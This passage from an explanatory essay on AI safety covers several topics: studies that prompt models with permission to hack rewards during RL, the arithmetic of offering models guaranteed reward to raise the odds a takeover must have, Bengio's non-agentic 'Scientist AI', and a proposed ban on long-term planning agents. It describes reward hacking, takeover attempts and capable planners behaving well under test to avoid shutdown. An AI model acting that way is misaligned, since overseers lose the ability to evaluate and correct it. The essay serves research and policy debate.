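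Permission to hack had to be in the prompt to work. Before RL, Jose and Stastny also trained the model on about 56,000 invented documents that presented hacking as a useful way to find flaws. The model came to approve of hacking and defended that view when challenged. But after RL it scored between 0.37 and 0.55 on their scale of misbehaviour, worse than the 0.25 to 0.36 of models that had hacked without permission. A model's stated attitude to hacking was therefore a poor predictor of how RL would affect it.

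In *Countdown-Code* (2026), two small Qwen models trained with a permissive prompt hacked almost every time, but they almost never did after the researchers removed the prompt. Another 2026 replication, by Golechha and others, found no measurable benefit from such prompts, and nobody has explained the difference.

The method has few drawbacks, although it can make a model learn to hack faster. These tests measured misbehaviour but not whether the model wanted reward. Permission to hack gives an agent that already plans to get reward no reason to stop.

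### Offers of cheap reward

If a model already wants reward, developers could give it some. They could even use the score to update a copy of the model that they never release. Offering reward raises the takeover threshold.

Suppose developers guarantee a share b of full reward to any model they don't catch undermining them, and let the quality of its work, s, decide the rest:

pay = b + (1 − b) × s.

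A model whose work scores 0.7 would normally earn a reward of 0.7. With b at 0.9 it earns 0.97, so if it expects no shutdown, a takeover attempt has to be more than 97% likely to succeed before it raises the model's expected reward. But perfect work now earns only 0.03 more than mediocre work, instead of 0.3 more, so the model may put in less effort. It may also stop cheating on work that nobody can check, which could make it more useful for safety research.

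The offer works only if the model believes it. If the model thinks there is an 80% chance that developers will keep the promise and expects to get nothing if they don't, the threshold falls to 78%. Cohen's agent has a horizon of a million years and would be unlikely to trust any promise for that long.

The offer could also backfire if the model wants power as well as reward, because once it had its reward it would be free to concentrate on power. A model that also cares about its users, however, might do better work once it has its reward.

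So far the idea has had only informal trials on language models. Developers would first have to find out what a model wants and how much of it would satisfy the model. A model asked directly may deny wanting anything, which could be true or could be an answer it has learned to give.

### Building predictors, or banning planners

In the 2025 paper that compares an AI to a grizzly bear, Bengio and his co-authors propose a "Scientist AI" that explains the world without acting in it. One part generates theories to account for data, the other uses those theories to answer questions, and both keep track of their uncertainty. The system has no goals, so the second assumption fails, along with everything that follows from it. The system still has to distinguish what a text claims from what is true, so the ambiguity between message and referent remains, but the system has no reason to interfere with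 the source of the text.

A developer who built only systems of this kind would give up coding agents, automated assistants and anything else that acts on its own. Bengio and his co-authors see two main uses for such a system: helping human scientists and checking the actions of other people's agents. To check an agent, the system could estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if that chance was low enough. The design's weak point is that someone could turn a good predictor into an agent by repeatedly asking which action would best achieve a goal and carrying out the answers. The design also differs greatly from current language models, which developers train with RL to produce answers that score well.

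In the 2024 *Science* article *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents*, Cohen, Bengio, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others proposed a law that would forbid developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents, whether or not the agents use RL. The law would also strictly control the resources needed to build them. They propose a ban because they think tests are unlikely to reveal the danger, since a capable planner would behave well in a test to avoid shutdown.

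The two proposals would apply very differently to the systems of 2026. Neither names these systems, so the table is an interpretation.

| System | Under the Scientist AI design | Under the *Science* proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Chat model that receives reward for each answer | Excluded if RL trained it to please raters | Allowed, since its reward depends on one answer |
| Coding agent that works for hours on a task | Excluded, because it acts | Probably allowed until it plans much further ahead |
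| The 1,200 OpenAI agents that shared a message board in July | Excluded | Unclear, since each had one task but the group's plans lasted for days |
| Agent trained continually on the results of months of work | Excluded | Forbidden once capable enough |

The ban would therefore spare most of the agents that companies sell, at least for now. A regulator couldn't use METR's time horizons to detect when that had changed, because they don't measure how far ahead a model plans. The July agents are the difficult case, because a regulator who looked only at the length of each agent's task would have missed a campaign that continued after individual agents had stopped.

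A regulator could inspect the episode length and discount factor that a developer uses, but a model may learn to look further ahead than its training required. Computing power is easier to measure, but the same chips could train either a long-term planner or a Scientist AI, so a limit on computing power alone would restrict both.
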